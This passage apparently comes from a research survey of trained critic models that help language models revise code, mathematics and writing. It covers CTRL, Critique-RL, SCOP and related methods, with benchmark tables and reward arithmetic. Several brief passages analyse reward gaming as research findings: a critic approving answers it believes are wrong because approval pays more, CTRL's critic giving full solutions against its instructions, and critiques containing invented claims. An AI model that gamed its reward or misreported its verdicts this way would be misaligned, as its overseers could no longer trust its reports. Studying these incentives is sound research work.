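| Stored general lessons (ExpeL) | 0.00 | 17.22 |
| Critic trained on how much its reflections helped | 12.78 | 21.67 |
| Critic trained on written reflections (SAMULE) | 20.00 | 29.44 |

The trained critics did best here, as in 2023, although the 3-billion-parameter critic that learned by imitation beat the one that learned from results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the imitation critic's training reflections by analysing failed attempts, comparing some of them with a valid plan, and summarising errors that recurred across tasks. Access to valid plans wasn't the main reason for the critic's success, because the pass rate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still 18.33% when Ge and colleagues withheld them.

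One failed plan cost $2,064 on a budget of $1,900 and booked one night in a flat with a two-night minimum. SAMULE's critic identified both faults. The critique from the critic trained on results was about geography and mealtimes, which had nothing to do with the failure. ExpeL's stored lessons were mostly about cost, and Ge and colleagues think they distracted the agent from other errors. On a different set of trip-planning problems, ExpeL's lessons worked better than both prompted reflections and the critic trained on results.

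This design differs from the 2023 one in four ways. After the first attempt, each agent follows its own path, so the critics comment on different outputs. The benchmark determines which plans need another attempt, which protects correct plans from bad critiques. The stored lessons are fixed in advance rather than matched to each case. The design also lacks an agent that retries without reflections, which would be the equivalent of direct refinement.

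Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, got a different order. They had GPT-5-mini analyse a smaller model's errors on training questions, and stored its reflections with the corrected answers. When the smaller model gets a new question wrong, the system retrieves similar cases and has the model answer again from scratch. These are average accuracies on nine benchmarks when an answer key identifies the wrong answers:

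| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reflections, three rounds (Reflexion) | 73.26 | 67.40 |
| Model trained on reflections (ReflectEvo) | 64.74 | 62.92 |
| Best of three independent answers | 69.08 | 59.78 |
| Retrieved reflections | 75.85 | 71.42 |

Retrieved reflections did best with both models, and ReflectEvo did worse than prompted reflections. ReflectEvo's result doesn't contradict RL4F or SAMULE, because ReflectEvo trains the model that answers the questions rather than a separate critic. The retrieved reflections came from a stronger model, but this explains only part of their success. When Llama used retrieved reflections that it had written itself, it still beat the best of three answers on all three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used for this check.

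In another of their experiments, Llama received the retrieved material before it answered, with no draft or revision. Average accuracy was 68.23%, compared with 68.05% when the model answered first, judged its answer without an answer key and regenerated it if necessary, and 64.19% with ordinary worked examples. For this model, the retrieved material was just as useful for preventing errors as for correcting them. Retrieving only correct solutions, without critiques, gave 65.94%, so the critiques added about two points.

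Retrieval did much worse in *Meta-Reflection* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a model with 72 billion parameters write reflections on training questions, then retrieved the most relevant ones for new questions. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.7% with the retrieved reflections and 78.4% without. On recognising what customers of an online shop wanted, the reflections lowered its score from 83.5% to 81.8%. Wang and colleagues blame reflections that suit the original problem but don't quite apply to the new one.

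Their own method stores reflections as trained vectors inside the model and reached 85.3% and 89.7% on the same two tasks. It combines training with retrieval but produces no readable critique, and the tests don't include prompted self-critique.

*When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025) compares ways of generating review comments on code. Fine-tuning and retrieval each improved the comments, and adding retrieval to fine-tuned models gave a smaller further improvement. Llama 3.1 with retrieval and no fine-tuning scored best. The scores measure how closely the comments match the wording of human ones, and no model revised any code in response to the comments.

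## Critics rewarded for successful revisions

RL4F rewarded its critic when GPT-3's revision resembled a reference text, so an edit could score well without repairing anything. Tests give a stricter reward for code, because a revised program either passes them or fails. Xie and colleagues use this reward to train the critic in CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The critic and the task model both start as Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and training updates only the critic.

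### Writing the first critiques with hints

The untrained model's critiques seldom led to a successful revision, so Xie and colleagues first needed better examples for it to imitate. They got these from the same model by letting it see test results. The task model writes a program, an isolated test environment runs it, and the outcome determines a hint for the critic:

| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
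| Passes every test | The draft is correct, so short positive feedback is best |
| Fails every test | The draft is entirely wrong, so ask for a fresh start |
| Passes some tests | The input, expected output and actual output of a failed test |
| Crashes | The code that failed and the error message |

The critic then writes its critique, with instructions not to mention the hint or give a direct solution. Xie and colleagues discard any critiques that still mention the hint. They then fine-tune the critic to write the remaining critiques from the problem and the program alone.

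The supervised critic's verdicts improved, but the revised programs did not. One possible reason is that some example critiques contain details that only the test run revealed. A critic that imitates them without seeing test results may learn to report failures it hasn't found.

### Comparing critiques of the same program

The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The critic writes a group of critiques of the same program, and the task model revises the program once for each critique. The reward R is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. With μ for the mean reward in the group and σ for its standard deviation, critique i has the *advantage*

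A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more probable and critiques with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a program crashes on an empty list, and the critic writes four critiques, each used to revise the program. One critique mentions the empty list, and its revision passes. The other three recommend clearer variable names, a faster loop and a different sorting method, and their revisions still crash. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The critique about the empty list has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

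If all four revisions fail, or all four pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The critic then gets no training signal favoring one critique over another, even if one was accurate and the rest were nonsense. Such groups are common on hard problems. If each revision has a 5% chance of passing, only about 19% of groups of four contain both a pass and a failure. Xie and colleagues use groups of eight, which raises that figure to about 34%.

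The critic can also learn from programs that already work. If seven critiques leave such a program intact and an eighth leads the task model to break it, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages the critic from giving similar advice.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, as in RL4F, but its learned estimate of the expected reward was unstable. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. But it credits every sentence of a successful critique, including any that didn't contribute to the success. If the critique about the empty list also included a false remark about sorting, training would make that remark more probable too.

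### Results on programming problems

These are the results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the task model:

| Critic | Solved (%) | Correction share | Regression share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted (self-critique) | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
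| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted, with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

As in the earlier figures, both kinds of change are shares of all programs, so for CTRL 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

The percentages fit a total of 825 programs, from five attempts at each of 165 problems. If so, reinforcement learning raised corrections from 29 to 39 and cut regressions from 25 to 7. Nearly two thirds of the improvement over the supervised critic came from the drop in regressions. The average F1 of the critic's verdicts hardly changed, rising from 68.55 to 69.10. The critic may have learned to give advice that does less harm when its verdict is wrong.

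The untrained critic with test results did exactly as well as CTRL. It broke no working programs, because the results showed which ones already worked. CTRL fixed more programs but broke a few, and it did so without running any code. Training a critic this way is therefore most useful when tests exist for the training problems but not for the problems the system will later face. When the new problems also have tests, prompting a general-purpose model with the results takes far fewer resources and, on this evidence, works as well.

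CTRL was also a better critic than GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was the stronger programmer, solving 20.61% of the problems on its first attempt. The two critics helped fix almost the same number of programs, but GPT-4o's advice broke more than twice as many as CTRL's.

### Why later rounds gain less

CTRL trains on a single round of critique and revision. Its accuracy kept rising over several rounds, but by less than the two-state model predicts from the first round's rates:

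| Rounds | Predicted accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Correction share | Regression share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The correction and regression shares compare the latest program with the first one. The shortfall arose because the correction share grew too slowly, rising by 4.73 points in the first round, 2.54 in the second and 0.85 in the third. The regression share stayed almost flat, so breaking programs that were initially correct doesn't explain the shortfall.

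Besides the easy errors running out, the stopping rule may contribute, because revision ends once the critic approves a program, even a wrong one. Some corrected programs may also have broken again in a later round, which would lower the correction share without counting as a regression. The critic had also trained only on first drafts, so its advice may be less useful for programs that have already been revised.

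Prompted critics did worse than CTRL over repeated rounds of critique. On MBPP+, a set of mostly basic programming tasks, five rounds with GPT-4o as the critic lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy from 77.83% to 74.60%, while five rounds with CTRL raised it to 78.68%.

### Other benchmarks and a stronger task model

Xie and colleagues also used the critic with GPT-4o as the task model, and tested both task models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. These are the percentages solved after one round:

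| Task model | Benchmark | No critic | Qwen2.5-Coder as critic | GPT-4o as critic | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 32.32 | 33.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 77.46 | 78.84 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 20.97 | 23.03 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 34.82 | 33.39 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.41 | 77.83 |

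With GPT-4o as the task model, CTRL scored lower on LiveCodeBench than both prompted critics, including the untrained version of itself, and was still behind both after five rounds. These gaps are small, but so are most of CTRL's leads outside CodeContests. Averaged over the three benchmarks, GPT-4o solved 44.75% of problems with CTRL after one round and 44.40% with its own critiques. The critic transfers to a stronger task model, but the clear evidence comes only from CodeContests.

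Qwen2.5-Coder's programs timed out more often after revision with CTRL's critiques. On LiveCodeBench, the rate rose from 10.54% for first drafts to 16.61% for revised programs. This may be because CTRL sometimes recommended slower methods. In one example, the task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft used a fast method but counted some substrings twice. The critique identified the double counting, then recommended checking every substring with nested loops, which is correct but slow on long strings.

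In another sample, the task was to decide whether a circle of numbers can match a list of which neighbours are equal and which are different. The critic recommended grouping the positions that must be equal, then checking that no pair marked as different falls within one group. This is a complete solution method, although the instructions forbid direct solutions. Rewarding a critic when the revised program passes encourages it to solve the problem and describe the answer.

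Revisions after CTRL critiques were also close to fresh attempts. Their average similarity to the original code was 0.313, compared with 0.482 after self-critique, on a scale where 1 means identical code. Xie and colleagues see this as a sign that CTRL recommends major changes where needed. But the experiments didn't include direct refinement, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the advice rather than from starting again. A useful control would have the task model write a new program whenever CTRL's verdict is "incorrect", without showing it the rest of the critique.

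### Rewarding the verdict as well

CTRL's verdicts barely improved during reinforcement learning, and the same problem appeared in later experiments on mathematics. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) first tried three rewards based only on the task model's answers. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right. The second was the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. The third was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

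With either of the first two rewards, the critic caused fewer regressions but not many more corrections. With the third, it caused more corrections but did not reduce regressions. Each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on either right answers or wrong answers and worsened them on the other group.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has a probability q of being right, and the task model leaves an answer alone if the critic approves it. If the critic objects, a right answer survives with probability k and a wrong one gets fixed with probability f. Under the first reward, the expected values are

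approve: q

object: q × k + (1 − q) × f

With k = 0.7 and f = 0.2, approving an answer gives the critic a higher expected reward whenever q is above 0.4. A critic that thinks an answer is probably wrong, with q at 0.45, therefore still does better by approving it. If the task model can't fix the error at all, f is 0 and the critic never gains reward by pointing it out.

The third reward makes approval worth only 0.2 × q, which raises the threshold to 0.77. The critic should therefore object even to an answer it gives a 75% chance of being right. The second reward subtracts the correctness of the first answer, which is the same for every critique of that answer, so it ranks those critiques exactly as the first reward does. This would explain why the two rewards led to similar behaviour.

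Critique-RL adds a reward for the verdict itself and trains in two stages. In the first stage, the critic gets 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the task model does next. In the second stage, the reward is

R(revised answer) + β₁ × R(verdict)

together with a penalty for moving far from the critic produced by the first stage. The main text gives β₁ as 0.2 and an appendix gives 0.9. In the example above, these values would raise the threshold for approval from 0.40 to 0.44 or 0.48, closer to the 0.50 at which the verdict simply reports what the critic believes.

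Xi and colleagues first fine-tuned the task model on worked solutions and example revisions, then kept it fixed. They also used CTRL's method to train a mathematics critic, so the comparison is between rewards and doesn't test Xie and colleagues' programming critic. These results use Qwen2.5-7B as both the task model and the critic. "Verdict" is the percentage of original answers that the critic judged correctly.

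| Critic | MATH | Verdict | GSM8K | Verdict | AQuA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | – | 75.66 | – | 63.39 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.84 | 67.59 | 78.77 | 79.42 | 59.45 | 68.67 |
| CTRL's method | 53.86 | 71.42 | 81.35 | 83.44 | 64.96 | 71.66 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 85.20 | 87.72 | 90.43 | 65.75 | 78.09 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02% is the average difference, in percentage points, between the first and last rows. The average gain over CTRL's method is 3.9 points, and the gain on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, is under one point. On two datasets not used in training, the average gain over having no critic is 5.7 points.

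Better verdicts account for only part of the improvement. When Xi and colleagues used the answer key instead of the critic's verdict to decide which answers needed revising, accuracy on MATH was 63.1% with Critique-RL and 57.6% with CTRL's method. The critic's explanations must also have become more useful, or at least more likely to contain the solution.

It is less clear that the training needs two separate stages. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping the first stage but keeping both rewards in the second lowered this by one point, to 47.6%. The first stage alone, which trains the critic only to judge answers, gave 45.9%, about the same as the 46.1% from CTRL's method, which trains the critic only on the results of revision.

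*RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for correct verdicts and successful revisions to train critics that reason at length before commenting on mathematical solutions. As in CTRL, supervised training produced better critiques, but not good enough ones, and reinforcement learning made them more useful.

### Is a trained critic the best use of the effort?

Xi and colleagues used MATH to compare training a critic with training the task model itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter task model's accuracy to 49.78%. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own answers, reached 56.52%, close to the 58.40% with Critique-RL. Unlike SCoRe, a separate critic can also help other task models.

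Critique-RL also compared well with majority voting. One answer with a critique and a revision takes three generations. It scored higher than a majority vote over three independent answers from the task model trained with reinforcement learning (52.39%), and higher than a vote over twelve (56.75%).

The gains were much smaller with stronger task models. With Qwen2.5-72B solving the problems, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, from 79.1% to 80.3%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, it raised accuracy from 84.6% to 86.6%. These models make few errors, and many of those are presumably too hard for a small critic.

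On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require university-level theorems, the same reasoning model appeared to gain far more, rising from 21.63% to 30.38%. But it reached 29.75% with the supervised critic, whose verdicts were right only 24.38% of the time. A critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.63% of the time, so the supervised critic must have approved most of the wrong answers. Accuracy still rose by eight points with this critic, most likely because the reasoning model had a second attempt, perhaps after leaving some of its first answers unfinished. A comparison with direct refinement would have tested this explanation, but Xi and colleagues did not include one.

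GPT-4o also examined 600 critiques that had preceded a successful correction. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality, and 96.2% had the right verdict. This suggests that few of the successful corrections followed a nonsensical critique. The sample excluded critiques that failed or made the answer worse, so it doesn't measure the critic's overall quality.

### Dialogue and summaries

Most writing tasks have no tests or answer key. For these tasks, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replace the correctness check with a judge model's preference. The task model writes five revisions from each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original response twice, once in each order. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average of the ten results is the *critique utility*. If the revisions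 win seven comparisons, tie one and lose two, the critique utility is 0.75.

The training differs from GRPO in that the critic doesn't write new critiques as it learns. Yu and colleagues collect four critiques of each response in advance and calculate how probable each one should become. With p for the original probability of critique c, p_θ for the new one and U for the critique utility, the target is

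log(p_θ(c) / p(c)) = U(c)/β − log Z

Here β controls how strongly the reward affects the critic, and Z is the same for all critiques of one response. If β is 0.5 and two equally probable critiques have utilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the better one should become e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, times as probable as the other. The critic therefore learns how much better one critique was, which it couldn't learn from a ranking alone.

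The experiment's two controls are direct refinement and a critic trained on the same critiques, but with the judge model choosing the better of two critiques instead of comparing revisions. The results below are average preference scores for the revision over the original response, multiplied by 100, so 50 would mean no improvement. The critics are based on Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 is the judge.

| Source of feedback | Dialogue | Summaries | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
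|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 75.2 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| Prompted critic | 75.8 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 68.7 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| Critic trained on preferred revisions | 87.0 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 76.2 | 78.3 |

The critic trained on revisions improved on direct refinement by about 12 points in dialogue and 8 in summaries, while the prompted critic added less than one point in either. Training on critiques that a judge preferred helped little and often hurt, so a judge's opinion of a critique seems to be a poor guide to how it will affect the revision.

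The judge may have favoured longer texts, but the critic trained on revisions also did better on tasks with known answers. On GSM8K, five task models solved an average of 42.05% of the problems at first, 54.42% after direct refinement, 58.11% with the prompted critic and 70.97% with the trained critic. Direct refinement alone achieved about 43% of the total gain.

People also compared the critiques and the revisions on 200 responses. They preferred the trained critic's revisions in 49.0% of cases and the prompted critic's in 26.5%. Against the much larger Llama-3-70B as a critic, the figures were 43.0% and 23.5%. The evaluators preferred the trained critic's critiques far more often than those of Llama-3-70B (66.0% to 15.5%), but only slightly more often than those of the critic trained on preferred critiques (38.0% to 29.5%). Even so, the trained critic's revisions won by nearly the same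 margin in both comparisons. In dialogue, however, the evaluators preferred both the critiques and the revisions of the critic trained on preferred critiques.

Yu and colleagues asked the evaluators for their main reason for preferring each critique they chose. The critic trained on revisions stood out for practical suggestions that the task model could easily follow. The critic trained on preferred critiques wrote richer analyses but vaguer advice, and it sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

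Xi and colleagues tried a similar approach on news summaries, with a reward model (a model trained to score texts) in place of the answer key. A prompted critic raised the average score from 19.69 to 19.94, and Critique-RL raised it to 20.81. The same reward model was used for training and for the final score, so Critique-RL's gain could partly reflect a critic that learned what this model scores highly.

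### One model in all three roles

A critic trained on a task model's old mistakes may be less useful once that model changes. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model over several rounds on critiques of its own solutions. In each round, the model was better at criticising the previous round's solutions than its current ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, critique accuracy in the third round was 32.5% on second-round solutions and 24.8% on the new ones.

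Their method, SCOP (Self-Critique via On-Policy training), avoids the lag by training one model to answer, critique and correct at the same time. The model writes an answer, several critiques of it, and several corrections for each critique. Each part earns its own reward:

- The answer earns 1 if it is right.
- A critique earns m/n, where n is the number of corrections written after it and m is the number that are right. It loses 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented claim.
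- A correction earns 1 plus a bonus if it is right.

If three of four corrections are right, the critique earns 0.75, but a detectable fabrication in the critique lowers this to −0.25. The penalty makes it harder for a false critique to earn the full reward when the corrections happen to be right. Averaging over several corrections also makes the reward depend less on luck than in CTRL, which uses a single revision.

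On a set of competition problems from MATH, Qwen2.5-7B trained with SCOP answered 71.3% correctly at first and 76.6% after critiquing its own answers. It corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 6.4%. SCoRe rose from 72.1% to 74.8%. (Another table in the same paper gives SCOP's final score as 78.6%, but the other methods' scores match.) Bao and colleagues also removed the critique reward and trained only on the correctness of the answers and corrections. Average accuracy on four mathematics datasets fell from 78.41% to 73.23%, so the critique reward contributed a good deal.

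The critique's effect during correction is harder to determine because the same model writes both the critique and the correction, as in *RealCritic*. The model could ignore the critique and solve the problem again. Bao and colleagues could test this by giving the model critiques of other problems and checking whether its corrections get worse.

*ReCrit* (2026) trains only the answering side of this exchange. The model answers a scientific question, reads feedback that may support the answer, oppose it or be neutral, and answers again. A reward for the final answer alone would be the same for a model that was wrong both times and one that gave up a right answer under criticism, so *ReCrit* gives a separate reward for each of the four combinations of right and wrong before and after the feedback. Taking the first answer into account matters here because the model being trained also writes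 the first answers, and they differ. It made no difference to the ranking of critiques in *Critique-RL*, where all the critiques in a comparison concerned the same answer.

### Critics from 2026

*ProCrit* (2026) extends these rewards to a critic that helps detect sarcasm in posts that combine pictures and text. Like Critique-RL, it rewards both the critic's judgement of the draft and the effect of its feedback on a fixed task model. Feedback that brings no visible improvement counts as neutral, which is meant to discourage generic comments.

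For agents, a final result may come too late to be useful. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains a small critic that comments while a coding agent is still working. The critic gives only high-level advice, and the agent, whose parameters stay fixed, carries out every step. This should make it harder for the critic to raise the score by writing the solution itself, as CTRL's critic nearly did with the circle of numbers.

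*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses the same lag as SCOP, but with a separate critic that develops alongside the agent. The critic may make only one or two suggestions. It sees the agent's official score before it comments, so it doesn't need to work out whether the attempt succeeded, which was the hardest part for CTRL and Critique-RL. But the method needs a reliable score for every attempt.

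The strongest task models tested with CTRL and Critique-RL were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both far behind the leading systems of 2026. A weaker critic can still help a stronger model somewhat. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40.00% of the problems from two years of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, wrote critiques for one that solved 71.67%. The stronger model's score rose to 75.00%, a gain of two problems out of 60.
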